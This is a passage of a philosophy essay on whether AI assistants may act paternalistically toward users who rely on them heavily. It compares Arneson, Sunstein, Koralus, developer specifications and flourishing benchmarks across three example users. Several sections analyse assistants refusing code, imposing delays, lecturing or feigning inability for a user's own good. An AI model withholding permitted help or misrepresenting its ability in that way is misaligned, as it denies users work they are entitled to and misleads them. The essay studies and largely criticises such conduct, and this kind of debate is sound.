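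*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* retells Arneson's hardest case, in which a healthy young man named Tom decides to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, such as someone else adopting a rabbit he wanted. Tom knows he would soon get over it. Feinberg's view implies that Tom has a right to go ahead, which Arneson finds unacceptable. *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) agrees that Arneson's treatment of such cases fits our intuitions, but argues that it depends on a problematic, "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests. Losing the ability to write code is far less serious than losing one's life, so a developer could agree with Arneson about Tom and still leave the programmer alone.

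Arneson also thinks the list gives a reason for restraint, because it includes autonomy. If an assistant withholds code from the programmer, the programmer keeps a skill but loses some control over how to work. If the loss of control outweighs the benefit of keeping the skill, the assistant has made the programmer's life worse by the list's own standard.

How much protection this gives depends on what autonomy means. Arneson takes it to mean pursuing goals one has adopted after reflection. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that if he gives this kind of autonomy enough weight to restrain paternalists, he comes close to accepting the endorsement constraint he rejected. Joseph Raz instead defined autonomy by its conditions, which are suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Arneson's definition gives a reason to respect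 the woman's arrangement, because she adopted it after reflection. But she may be losing both her independence and the mental abilities she would need to live differently, which is a reason to worry about the arrangement under Raz's definition.

### From mentioning a cost to withholding help

The fourth step depends on what the assistant does. The table applies the two main definitions to five things an assistant might do to preserve the programmer's skill without asking permission.

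| What the assistant does | Gerald Dworkin's definition | Quong's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions once that the skill may fade | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic if it only informs |
| Explains its code unless told not to | Not paternalistic if the default is open and easy to change | Depends on the developer's reason |
| Asks "are you sure?" or imposes a delay | Mildly paternalistic | Usually paternalistic |
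| Gives a lesson instead of the code | Paternalistic if the programmer has a claim to the code | Paternalistic |
| Refuses to help | Paternalistic if the programmer has a claim to help | Paternalistic |

Mentioning a drawback is like putting a warning on a cigarette packet, which Gerald Dworkin thinks does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. Mill would have allowed much more, since he thought we could reason and even plead with people as long as they made the final decision. Quong's definition does not cover a single mention either, because a developer who thinks the programmer lacks a fact has not judged the programmer incapable of using it. By the tenth mention, however, the programmer has the fact, and the assistant is treating them as someone who has failed to take it in.

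Information can still do harm. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, cites research finding that some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use, and that the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. The warnings also had less effect on people with poor self-control than on others. A remark about neglected friends might similarly sadden the bereaved man without getting him out of the house, and might lead a sociable user to start seeing friends out of duty.

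A default is a typical nudge. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing their incentives. Gerald Dworkin doubts that nudges are paternalistic in the traditional sense, and suggests that "benevolence" would describe them as well. But he takes seriously the worry that hidden nudges limit people's autonomy, at least when people would reject the influence if they learned of it. A developer can avoid this problem by disclosing the default, which may do little to weaken its effect. In a study of end-of-life care cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a default worked just as well when people knew why someone had chosen it.

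Friction takes up the programmer's time and attention. Sunstein classes "are you sure?" queries and extra clicks as moderate paternalism, and an outright or near-outright ban as high paternalism. The same delay can be easier to defend for one user than another. A pause before the answer helps the maths student do what she set out to do, but only annoys a programmer who has already decided.

An assistant that teaches users instead of doing tasks for them can be paternalistic, even though it treats them as able to learn. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, points out that people often do not want to choose, and that institutions override their wishes by making them choose. If the woman asks which job to take and the assistant replies only with questions to help her decide, it overrides her own decision to leave the choice to someone else. Consent weakens this objection.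 Philosophy students who knew when they enrolled that their department required logic have less to complain about, and so do users of an assistant that its developer openly sells as a tutor.

Refusing to help is the hardest act to classify. Under Shiffrin's definition, refusing to help a friend put up shelves is paternalistic if you refuse because you think the friend should rely less on other people, but not if you refuse because you have a bad back. Gerald Dworkin's definition requires us to decide first whether the friend had any claim to help. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant has a stronger claim than one who uses a free assistant. Pretending to be unable to help would be worse than refusing, because the programmer would not know there was a decision to dispute.

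So the argument succeeds against an assistant that delays helping people, instructs them or refuses their requests without their agreement. It doesn't succeed against every assistant with a list, because a developer can give an assistant a list without making it do these things.

### One list for millions of people

A critic could reply that judging these acts one at a time misses the main danger. A grandmother who keeps mentioning marriage affects one family, whereas a developer's default moves millions of people in the same direction, so any mistake in the list affects them all. If every major assistant discouraged people from confiding in machines, we might never find out that some people do well that way. Mill wanted people to try different ways of living partly because nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

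The developer also has commercial interests. Sunstein imagines AI retirement advisers that enrol workers in plans with high fees, and calls those that serve the provider at the workers' expense "fiendish". The temptation is less obvious with reliance. A developer that earns money when people return has no commercial reason to send the bereaved man back to his friends, so doing this would be some evidence of good faith. But the developer also chooses the goods on the list, and it could leave out whatever its product erodes, or define friendship loosely enough to include the product. Users would find either hard to detect.

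The assistant also knows little about each user's life. The bereaved man may sing in a choir on Sundays and never mention it. One of Arneson's reasons for restraint is that laws are too blunt to fit each person's circumstances. An assistant is less blunt, because it can ask the man how he spends his weekends. Calboli and Engelen argue that AI could personalise nudges to fit each person's own ends better, though they warn that governments cannot simply copy what companies have achieved.

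Arneson also worries that when a government publicly separates people who choose well from people who choose badly, it stigmatises the second group and may make them feel less capable. Personalising makes this worry more serious, because an assistant that warns only the users it considers vulnerable in effect tells each of them that they are vulnerable. A developer can avoid this insult by warning everyone, but that wastes the time of people who were never at risk.

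Leaving people alone can also harm them. Arneson argues that people who already choose well gain little from paternalistic policies, while people who choose badly can gain a lot and tend to have worse lives to begin with. He therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism may be "an ideology of the good choosers". This argument works only if the policy reaches the people who need it, and the research on warnings for sugary drinks suggests that mild measures can fail to reach them.

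A developer's reach, commercial interest and ignorance are good reasons to prefer mild acts to severe ones and to publish the list. They are weaker reasons for having no list, because a developer without one still has to choose how its assistant responds to a lonely man, and would have the same reach and interests when choosing.

### Whether a developer should be neutral

Many liberals think governments should not take sides about what makes a life good. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people will always reach different religious and philosophical views, and that a state should justify its basic laws with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. Quong extends this to policies that force nobody to do anything. He argues that if a government subsidises opera because opera is good for people, it implies that they would not spend the money as well themselves.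 Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments should instead help people to live well, and that this is compatible with freedom as long as they respect people's autonomy and generally do not coerce them.

Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, which can coerce people who cannot easily leave. He did not ask churches or universities to be neutral. A developer looks more like a university than a state in this respect. A company that openly sold an assistant for people who want to live more sociably would wrong nobody.

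General-purpose assistants are less like this. People come to them for help with a spreadsheet, not for a view of the good life, and only a few companies make the best ones. Leaving is also hard for users like the translator who can no longer do much of her work unaided. The more people rely on an assistant, the harder it is for them to switch to another developer's, and the stronger the case for neutrality becomes.

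Quong's argument applies to developers even if users can leave, because it concerns what a measure implies about people and not whether it coerces them. An assistant designed to steer users towards their friends may imply that they cannot be trusted to look after their own friendships. The developer could answer that it had to choose some default and did not want one that isolates people. That answer is convincing for a default, but not for repeated reminders.

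A neutral developer could still protect the woman. Rawls counted the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good as one of citizens' two moral powers, and people need it whatever they believe a good life to be. So Rawls and Raz could both support an assistant that takes some care not to weaken her practical reason. They would disagree about steering the bereaved man towards friendship or the programmer towards achievement, since some people's views of a good life have little place for either. Philosophers who write lists of goods agree more about friendship than about practical reason, so a neutral developer would protect practical reason even though several of their lists omit it.

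### Choice engines and their critics

Sunstein is the best-known defender of AI that guides people for their own benefit. He proposes the choice engine, a tool that recommends options based on people's answers to questions about themselves and their preferences. Suppose a fuel-efficient car costs $800 more than the alternative and would save its owner $8,000 over ten years. Many buyers would give too much weight to the $800, because people tend to neglect the future. A choice engine could point this out, rank the cars as good, better and best, and leave the buyer free to pick any of them.

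Sunstein argues in *Liberal AI* (2026) that AI tools can respect people's autonomy and dignity while correcting for missing information and biases. He wants laws against tools that deceive or manipulate people, or that serve their makers' interests. But he does not oppose all compulsion. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he writes that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, but that supporters of nudging might accept mandates and bans where the evidence of harm is very strong.

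Choice engines do not need an objective list. Sunstein's car buyer already wants to save money, and the engine helps the buyer do so. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, still thinks such guidance threatens autonomy when AI provides it on a large scale. He describes a dilemma in which people who refuse AI's help may find modern life too complicated to manage, while people who accept it may end up with priorities that did not come from them, in a sort of "autocomplete for life".

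Supporters of nudging often reply that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus rejects this, arguing that an employer can require each worker to say yes or no to a pension instead of enrolling them by default, and that wording makes little difference to many choices. He compares the claim to saying that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities, when many old towns grew without a plan.

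The comparison is less apt for an assistant, because a developer trains it deliberately and knows that some kinds of answer encourage more reliance than others. But Koralus is right that a developer can often ask users what they want instead of deciding for them. He also cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If nudges are that weak, they can't help or harm people much, so his warning depends on AI being far more persuasive than a nudge on a pension form.

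The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. Sunstein's reading of Mill focuses on the claim that people know their own circumstances best, which AI could make false. The essay replies that this reading leaves out Mill's point about developing judgment. A woman who lets an engine choose one car loses almost nothing. But the better the engine does, the more reason she has to defer to it, and her own judgment falls further behind as she does.

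This criticism is persuasive about jobs and marriages, but much less so about cars. Few people become wiser by comparing fuel consumption, and leaving that to an engine may give them more time for decisions that matter to them. The criticism also assumes that having good judgment is better for the woman even if she is content and the engine's choices turn out well, which the critics might hesitate to put on a list. This assumption is easy for an objective-list theorist to accept, but inconsistent with the view that only her endorsement counts.

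Koralus wants AI to ask questions and support open-ended inquiry instead of steering people towards answers. But if the woman wanted an answer, Sunstein's point about forced choosing applies, and the questions are paternalistic too. Koralus could reasonably reply that nobody has to use such a system. That defence relies on users' consent, and a developer with a published list of goods could use it too.

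### When an endorsement test is paternalistic

An endorsement test might still be paternalistic, even though it is meant to defer to the person. Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) explains why. Berlin worried about political thinkers who divide each person into an everyday self with passing desires and a "real" self that is rational and wants what is truly good. Anyone who claims to know what the real self wants can ignore what people say and bully them on behalf of selves they do not recognise.

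Berlin distinguished two claims an official might make when interfering with a man for his own good. The official might admit to coercing him for a good he is too blind to see. Berlin accepted that this may sometimes be true, and the coercion even justified. Or the official might say that the man is not being coerced at all, because his real self has agreed. Berlin thought this second claim a monstrous pretence, since it treats what a man would choose if he were someone different as what he has chosen.

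Idealised endorsement invites paternalism. Suppose one assistant refuses to write the programmer's code on the grounds that a better-informed version of the programmer would want to stay in practice, and another refuses because competence is on its list of goods. Both have overridden someone who said no. The programmer can dispute the second assistant's reason by arguing that the skill is not worth the effort, but it is harder to dispute the first assistant's prediction that the programmer would agree if they knew more.

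Both refusals can be paternalistic under the usual definitions. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts an interference as paternalistic if it is for people's own good and goes against their will, lacks their consent, or is contrary or indifferent to their values. A refusal that fits the programmer's ideal values still goes against the programmer's will. Arneson holds that paternalism is essentially overriding someone's own evaluation of what is good for them, and that giving effect to people's current evaluations is not paternalistic. On this view, an assistant is paternalistic if it acts on an imagined self's evaluation against the user's own, but not if it applies only the user's present endorsement.

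Retrospective endorsement is also open to the charge of paternalism. Arneson describes young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their choice is voluntary, and stopping them would be just as paternalistic even if they were later grateful. Likewise, if an assistant refuses to write the woman's messages to her partner because she will be glad of it in ten years, it is overruling the person she is now.

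Sunstein's critics also suspect that anyone who describes the ideal self is relying on a hidden list of goods. The Cosmos Institute complains that a choice engine must decide which of a person's habits are biases and which are preferences. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, says that in his behavioural economics the state tries to determine what is objectively good for its citizens.

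Defenders of idealised endorsement can give the same answer as list theorists, that a theory of what is good for people does not imply that anyone should interfere. They can also follow OpenAI in refusing to treat a prediction of what someone would endorse as that person's decision, so that the assistant never acts on behalf of a "real self".

The woman could also decide in advance. Arneson reports Feinberg's view that people may bind their future selves by voluntary choices. If she told the assistant today to refuse whenever she asked it to choose a job for her, she would have consented to its refusal next year, and the assistant would not need a list of goods or a guess about her ideal self. But she would have to see the danger before her judgment weakened, and people who start by asking about a washing machine rarely expect to need such an instruction.

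## Rules that combine a list of goods with endorsement

If the woman tells her assistant never to choose a job for her, she has named a good she wants to keep, and the assistant protects it with her approval. Anthropic and OpenAI have, to some extent, combined lists and endorsement in other ways. Both leave most decisions to the user but have also written down a few things they expect to be good for nearly everyone.

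### Partial lists in the developers' documents

Soon after giving the endorsement test, Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. They write that people often see flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and see paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. They add that people generally recognise honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth as real care.

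The passage lists ways to treat people, but it also implies at least two goods, connection and growth, that don't depend on the user wanting them. Encouraging connection or growth would hardly be a sign of care unless these were usually good for people.

Askell and Carlsmith appeal to common agreement instead of a theory, much as Reichlin treats what most people want and welcome as evidence of what is good. This works well for friendship. It is less helpful for the woman, because traditional wisdom about letting somebody else run one's life includes praise both for thinking for oneself and for obeying a parent, a husband or an abbot. The passage also has no ranking, so two careful readers could disagree about how often Claude may mention the bereaved man's friends before encouragement becomes moralizing.

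The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* raised similar concerns in a section on respecting real-world ties, which warned against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The October 2026 revision keeps this idea under the value of human agency. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), OpenAI wants GPT to encourage users' involvement with the people around them, as far as this fits their goals, and not to replace those relationships. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to learn, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. OpenAI adds that GPT should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

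This list includes relationships and skills, but the user's goals override both. The programmer doesn't want to keep the skill and so gets the code without comment. The bereaved man could say that his goal is to be left in peace.

Newsroom America describes the guidance on agency as a set of defaults, and Constantin reports that both users and developers can change most of the Spec's defaults. Developers are companies that build products on OpenAI's models. A firm selling a companion app might therefore be able to switch off the encouragement to see friends, whether or not the bereaved man approves.

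OpenAI has also committed, as it explained in March 2026, to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment is welcome, but applying it requires some view of what benefits people. The bereaved man spends an hour on the site every evening, and the dispute is about whether that hour benefits him.

The two companies also picture the helper differently. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. OpenAI's value of care, in Newsroom America's summary, means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI has played down an earlier instruction to love humanity, and objects to its treating this as a matter of style. The difference affects what an assistant may reasonably bring up, since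 most of us would let a friend ask why we never see anyone any more but would be surprised if an accountant asked.

For users aged 13 to 17, OpenAI relies much less on endorsement. Its 2025 Spec allows some rules to vary with a user's age, and users cannot override these rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. 日本時事新聞 reports that the October revision moved the principles for teenagers into the section on minimising harm, under which GPT should, for example, involve a trusted adult when safety is at stake. A fifteen-year-old who is delighted to have an AI as a best friend cannot waive these protections by saying so. This fits Nussbaum's view that children must sometimes exercise an ability in order to have it as adults. But an age limit identifies people whose approval is unreliable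 only crudely, since a recently bereaved man of seventy may judge worse than many sixteen-year-olds.

### What two benchmarks count as good for users

Researchers have also turned lists of goods into tests for AI models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions in seven areas: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial and material stability, and faith and spirituality. All except faith and spirituality match a widely used measure of flourishing by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

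The overall score is a geometric mean, so a low score in one area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would get about 66, compared with 71 on an ordinary average. This is a mild version of Nussbaum's rule that a surplus of one good cannot make up for a shortage of another. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100. Models scored particularly low on faith, character and meaning.

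Finnis would approve of the entry for faith, but Hurka and Fletcher have nothing like it on their lists. A developer who trained a model to raise this score would be siding with Finnis on behalf of every user, including atheists. The benchmark also has no separate area for autonomy or practical reason. An assistant that made all the woman's decisions could still do well in most of the seven areas by finding her a better job, improving her finances and calming her quarrels.

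HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), has almost the opposite emphasis. It scores an assistant on whether it asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating people's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, and maintains social boundaries. The researchers chose these six criteria themselves, drawing on theories of agency and on common uses of AI. They found low to moderate support for agency in the models of the time. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. This may be because an assistant that cares how people's lives go is more inclined to argue with their values, but the benchmark does not show that this is the cause.

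Both benchmarks use AI models to grade what an assistant writes, and neither follows real users afterwards. An assistant that always advised the bereaved man to ring his friends might score well on relationships whether or not he ever rang them. The scores still show what each group wants assistants to protect. Choosing one benchmark over the other is therefore much like choosing between lists of goods, though a developer might not notice the similarity.

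### Flourishing with the user as its author

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should make flourishing an explicit aim. Its sixteen authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but could not derive from this what a good life is. In their view, a model trained only to avoid harm can still behave in many ways that are "not-unsafe" but not reliably good for anyone. They hope that training models towards something good would also prevent faults such as sycophancy, which developers now correct one by one, sometimes after they have caused harm.

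Their account of flourishing looks like an objective list. It covers health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships, although they stress that what makes a life good may vary between cultures and individuals. But they also want flourishing to be "user-authored". They favour consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them act in line with their higher-order goals, and oppose technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. One person might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might choose one that supports their long-term development.

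This would allow a developer to offer a strict assistant to one user and a permissive one to another, with the consent of both. But Laukkonen and colleagues expect the definition of flourishing to be central to future research, and until somebody settles it, the word "authored" is ambiguous. Suppose the bereaved man's own account of flourishing has no place for friends. If the assistant still tries to support his friendships, he is not really the author. If it stops, flourishing is whatever he says it is, and the assistant no longer follows the research on what helps people to flourish. Laukkonen and colleagues reject the second option because they do not want AI to satisfy preferences "regardless of whether they are appropriate or not", so somebody has to decide which preferences are inappropriate.

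They also let communities, as well as individuals, write the view of the good life. The two can conflict, as when a religious community wants assistants to encourage loyalty and a member wants help deciding whether to leave. Most people have never written down a view of the good life and will not do so to set up an app, so in practice whoever chose the default will have written it for them. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend many centres of oversight instead of one, which would limit the power of any one company's default but would not make that default the user's own view.

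### Four combined rules

Part of the difficulty is that a list can do several different jobs. It can supply questions, mark out a few abilities for protection, tell the assistant when to speak, or record what a particular person wants to keep. Each of these produces a different rule:

- Guided reflection: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if P approves of R after considering how it affects each good on a published list.
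- Protected judgment: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if P approves of R on reflection, and R leaves P able to reflect, reasonably well informed about its effects, and free of influences that bypass P's judgment.
- Serious losses: the assistant goes along with any reliance R that person P approves of, and raises a concern if and only if it has good evidence that R is costing P a listed good and that the loss is severe or hard to reverse.
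- Personal list: reliance R is acceptable for person P if and only if it does no serious damage to anything on a list that P has written and can change at any time.

Unlike the hybrid theories of Parfit and Raz, these rules are not accounts of what wellbeing is, so a desire theorist and a list theorist could both adopt any of them, though for different reasons.

Idealised endorsement requires people to know "the relevant facts" but leaves open which facts are relevant. Guided reflection uses the list of goods to identify them. An assistant would ask the programmer about the fading skill and the bereaved man about his friends, and would then accept their answers.

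The rule has support from Khader, who treats a preference that seems to conflict with basic flourishing as a reason to talk to the person, because an outsider may have misunderstood the situation. The bereaved man might explain that his friends all knew the person who died and that he cannot bear their sympathy yet. That is a reason to wait, and an assistant that only counted his invitations would have missed it. But the development workers Khader advises can also meet the neighbours and revise their idea of flourishing after enough conversations. An assistant hears only the user's side, and its list will stay the same unless the developer collects users' comments on the list and revises it.

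Guided reflection is weak because it relies on the user's final judgment, which reliance may already have damaged. The assistant's phrasing could also affect the answers. "Do you have enough company?" and "Do you mind that nobody rings you any more?" are about the same good, but the user might answer them differently. Going through a long list for every new habit would also be unbearable, so a developer would have to save the questions for habits that matter.

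Protected judgment directly addresses the damage to judgment. It uses only the conditions that an endorsement test already needs, and a developer that wants to stay neutral about the good life can defend it. It would keep the woman able to assess the assistant's choices. The assistant might sometimes ask which of three jobs she would take, and why, before giving its own answer. Her approval of the arrangement is informative if she can still give reasons and notice when the assistant's reasons are poor, but it shows very little if she can only say she will take whichever job it recommends.

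This rule does not protect someone who reflects well but is losing something else. The programmer could lose a craft and the bereaved man his last friend, and both could describe the loss accurately while it happened. The developer must also decide how much ability to reflect is enough. Plenty of people reflected badly on their lives before they had assistants, and under a high standard almost any reliance would be unacceptable for them. If the standard is low, the developer might not detect a problem until the woman could no longer be talked out of it. The rule also overrides her if she decides with a clear head to give up her judgment, so a developer that adopts it cannot claim to always defer to users.

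The rule about serious losses is the least intrusive, because the assistant says nothing in most cases and never refuses. Reversibility affects how much is lost if the assistant waits. Let *q* be the probability that the loss is real, *L* its size, *r* the chance that a remark would prevent it, and *c* the downside of making the remark, including the annoyance. Speaking is worthwhile when *qrL* is greater than *c*. The assistant can wait for better evidence if the programmer could relearn to code next year as easily as now, because *r* will not change. But if the bereaved man's friends are giving up on him, *r* falls every month, and he may have no friends left to call by the time *q* is close to 1.

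The formula makes the rule look more exact than it is, because lists of goods do not include values for *L*. Gradual losses are a worse problem. Suppose the man has eight friends and loses touch with one every three months. An assistant that compares each month with the one before will never find a severe loss, and after two years he will have no friends. Losing the eighth friend will also harm him far more than losing the first, so the rule is most likely to produce a warning when a warning can help least. The assistant would do better to compare his life now with his life when he started using it. It can do that only if he told it enough at the time and it still has that information.

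A personal list avoids the charge that a company has decided what is good for people. 日本時事新聞 describes a small example from OpenAI's new Spec, in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake to order the cake straight away, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse outright, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

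This is sensible for cake, but when a habit lasts for years, the user may call every occasion an exception, and it becomes hard to say whether the list or the habit is the person's considered view. The people most at risk are also the least likely to write a list. The bereaved man did not plan to drop his friends, and the woman would probably ask her assistant to write her list. An assistant could infer a list from what people say and do, but OpenAI wants GPT to keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred. People may also leave out whatever they have stopped expecting, which is the problem of adaptive preferences. A list that the man wrote before his bereavement would be better evidence of what he values than one he wrote last week, but it would also be out of date.

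### Verdicts on the three cases

The table applies the main tests and the four combined rules to the three users.

| | Programmer | Bereaved man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present approval | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Idealised endorsement | Probably acceptable, perhaps with more questions to the assistant | Unclear while he is grieving | Probably acceptable, unless the assistant has changed her values |
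| Objective list alone | A small loss, or none if the new work is as demanding | A serious loss, partly offset by comfort | A serious loss on Finnis's list; on Hurka's or Fletcher's, mainly harm to her relationship |
| Capabilities | No objection while access is secure | No objection while his friends would still welcome him | No objection while she could still decide for herself |
| Guided reflection | Acceptable if the programmer still approves | Acceptable if he still approves, but worth asking again later | Acceptable if she still approves |
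| Protected judgment | Acceptable | Acceptable unless grief stops him from reflecting | Unacceptable if she can no longer assess the arrangement |
| Serious losses | The assistant says nothing | The assistant speaks up | The assistant speaks up about jobs and her partner, but not purchases |
| Personal list | Acceptable if coding is not on the programmer's list | Depends on whether he listed friendship | Depends on her list, and on who wrote it |

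There is little disagreement about the programmer. The main practical worry is that access might end, and the assistant's developer could reduce that worry by giving long notice before raising prices or withdrawing the product.

List theorists and defenders of endorsement differ over the bereaved man mainly because they disagree about whether his approval can make up for a lost good. They could still agree on what to do. Neither can be confident that his present view will last, and his friends may not wait for him to settle on one. So a defender of endorsement has a reason to want him asked soon, even without believing that friendship is good for everyone.

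In the woman's case, much depends on which goods are on the list. Fletcher's list and protected judgment give different results because Fletcher's list omits practical reason, while protected judgment is almost entirely about it. Sen and Nussbaum could accept her arrangement now and object to it in five years, even if her days stayed exactly the same. Guided reflection is weakest here because she would have to use the ability being assessed to answer questions about it.

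The bereaved man's case is the easiest to put into words. Suppose he mentions one evening that a friend called Peter has stopped inviting him to a weekly quiz. An assistant that followed the rule about serious losses would speak up, and guided reflection suggests the form. It might say:

> You've told me about three friends you used to see and don't any more, and now Peter has stopped asking. I only know what you tell me here, so I may have the wrong idea. But people who don't hear back tend to give up after a while. Are you content to let these friendships go, or is seeing anyone too much at the moment? If it's too much, you could send Peter a line to say so, and he'd know to try again later. We can go on talking in the evenings either way, and if you'd rather I left this alone, I will.

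The assistant starts with what he has said, because he may have other company that he has never mentioned. It then points out that the friendships may not be there later, which he may not have considered. It asks whether he no longer wants friends or is too tired for them, since he would turn down a quiz in either case. The message to Peter is useful only if he is too tired, and it is better that he writes it himself, because Peter would want to hear from him.

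If he says he is content, the assistant should drop the subject and continue the conversation. An assistant that judged only by present approval would never have raised it. One that worked only from a list would have no reason to treat his answer as final, and its developer would have to decide separately how many times it may ask.
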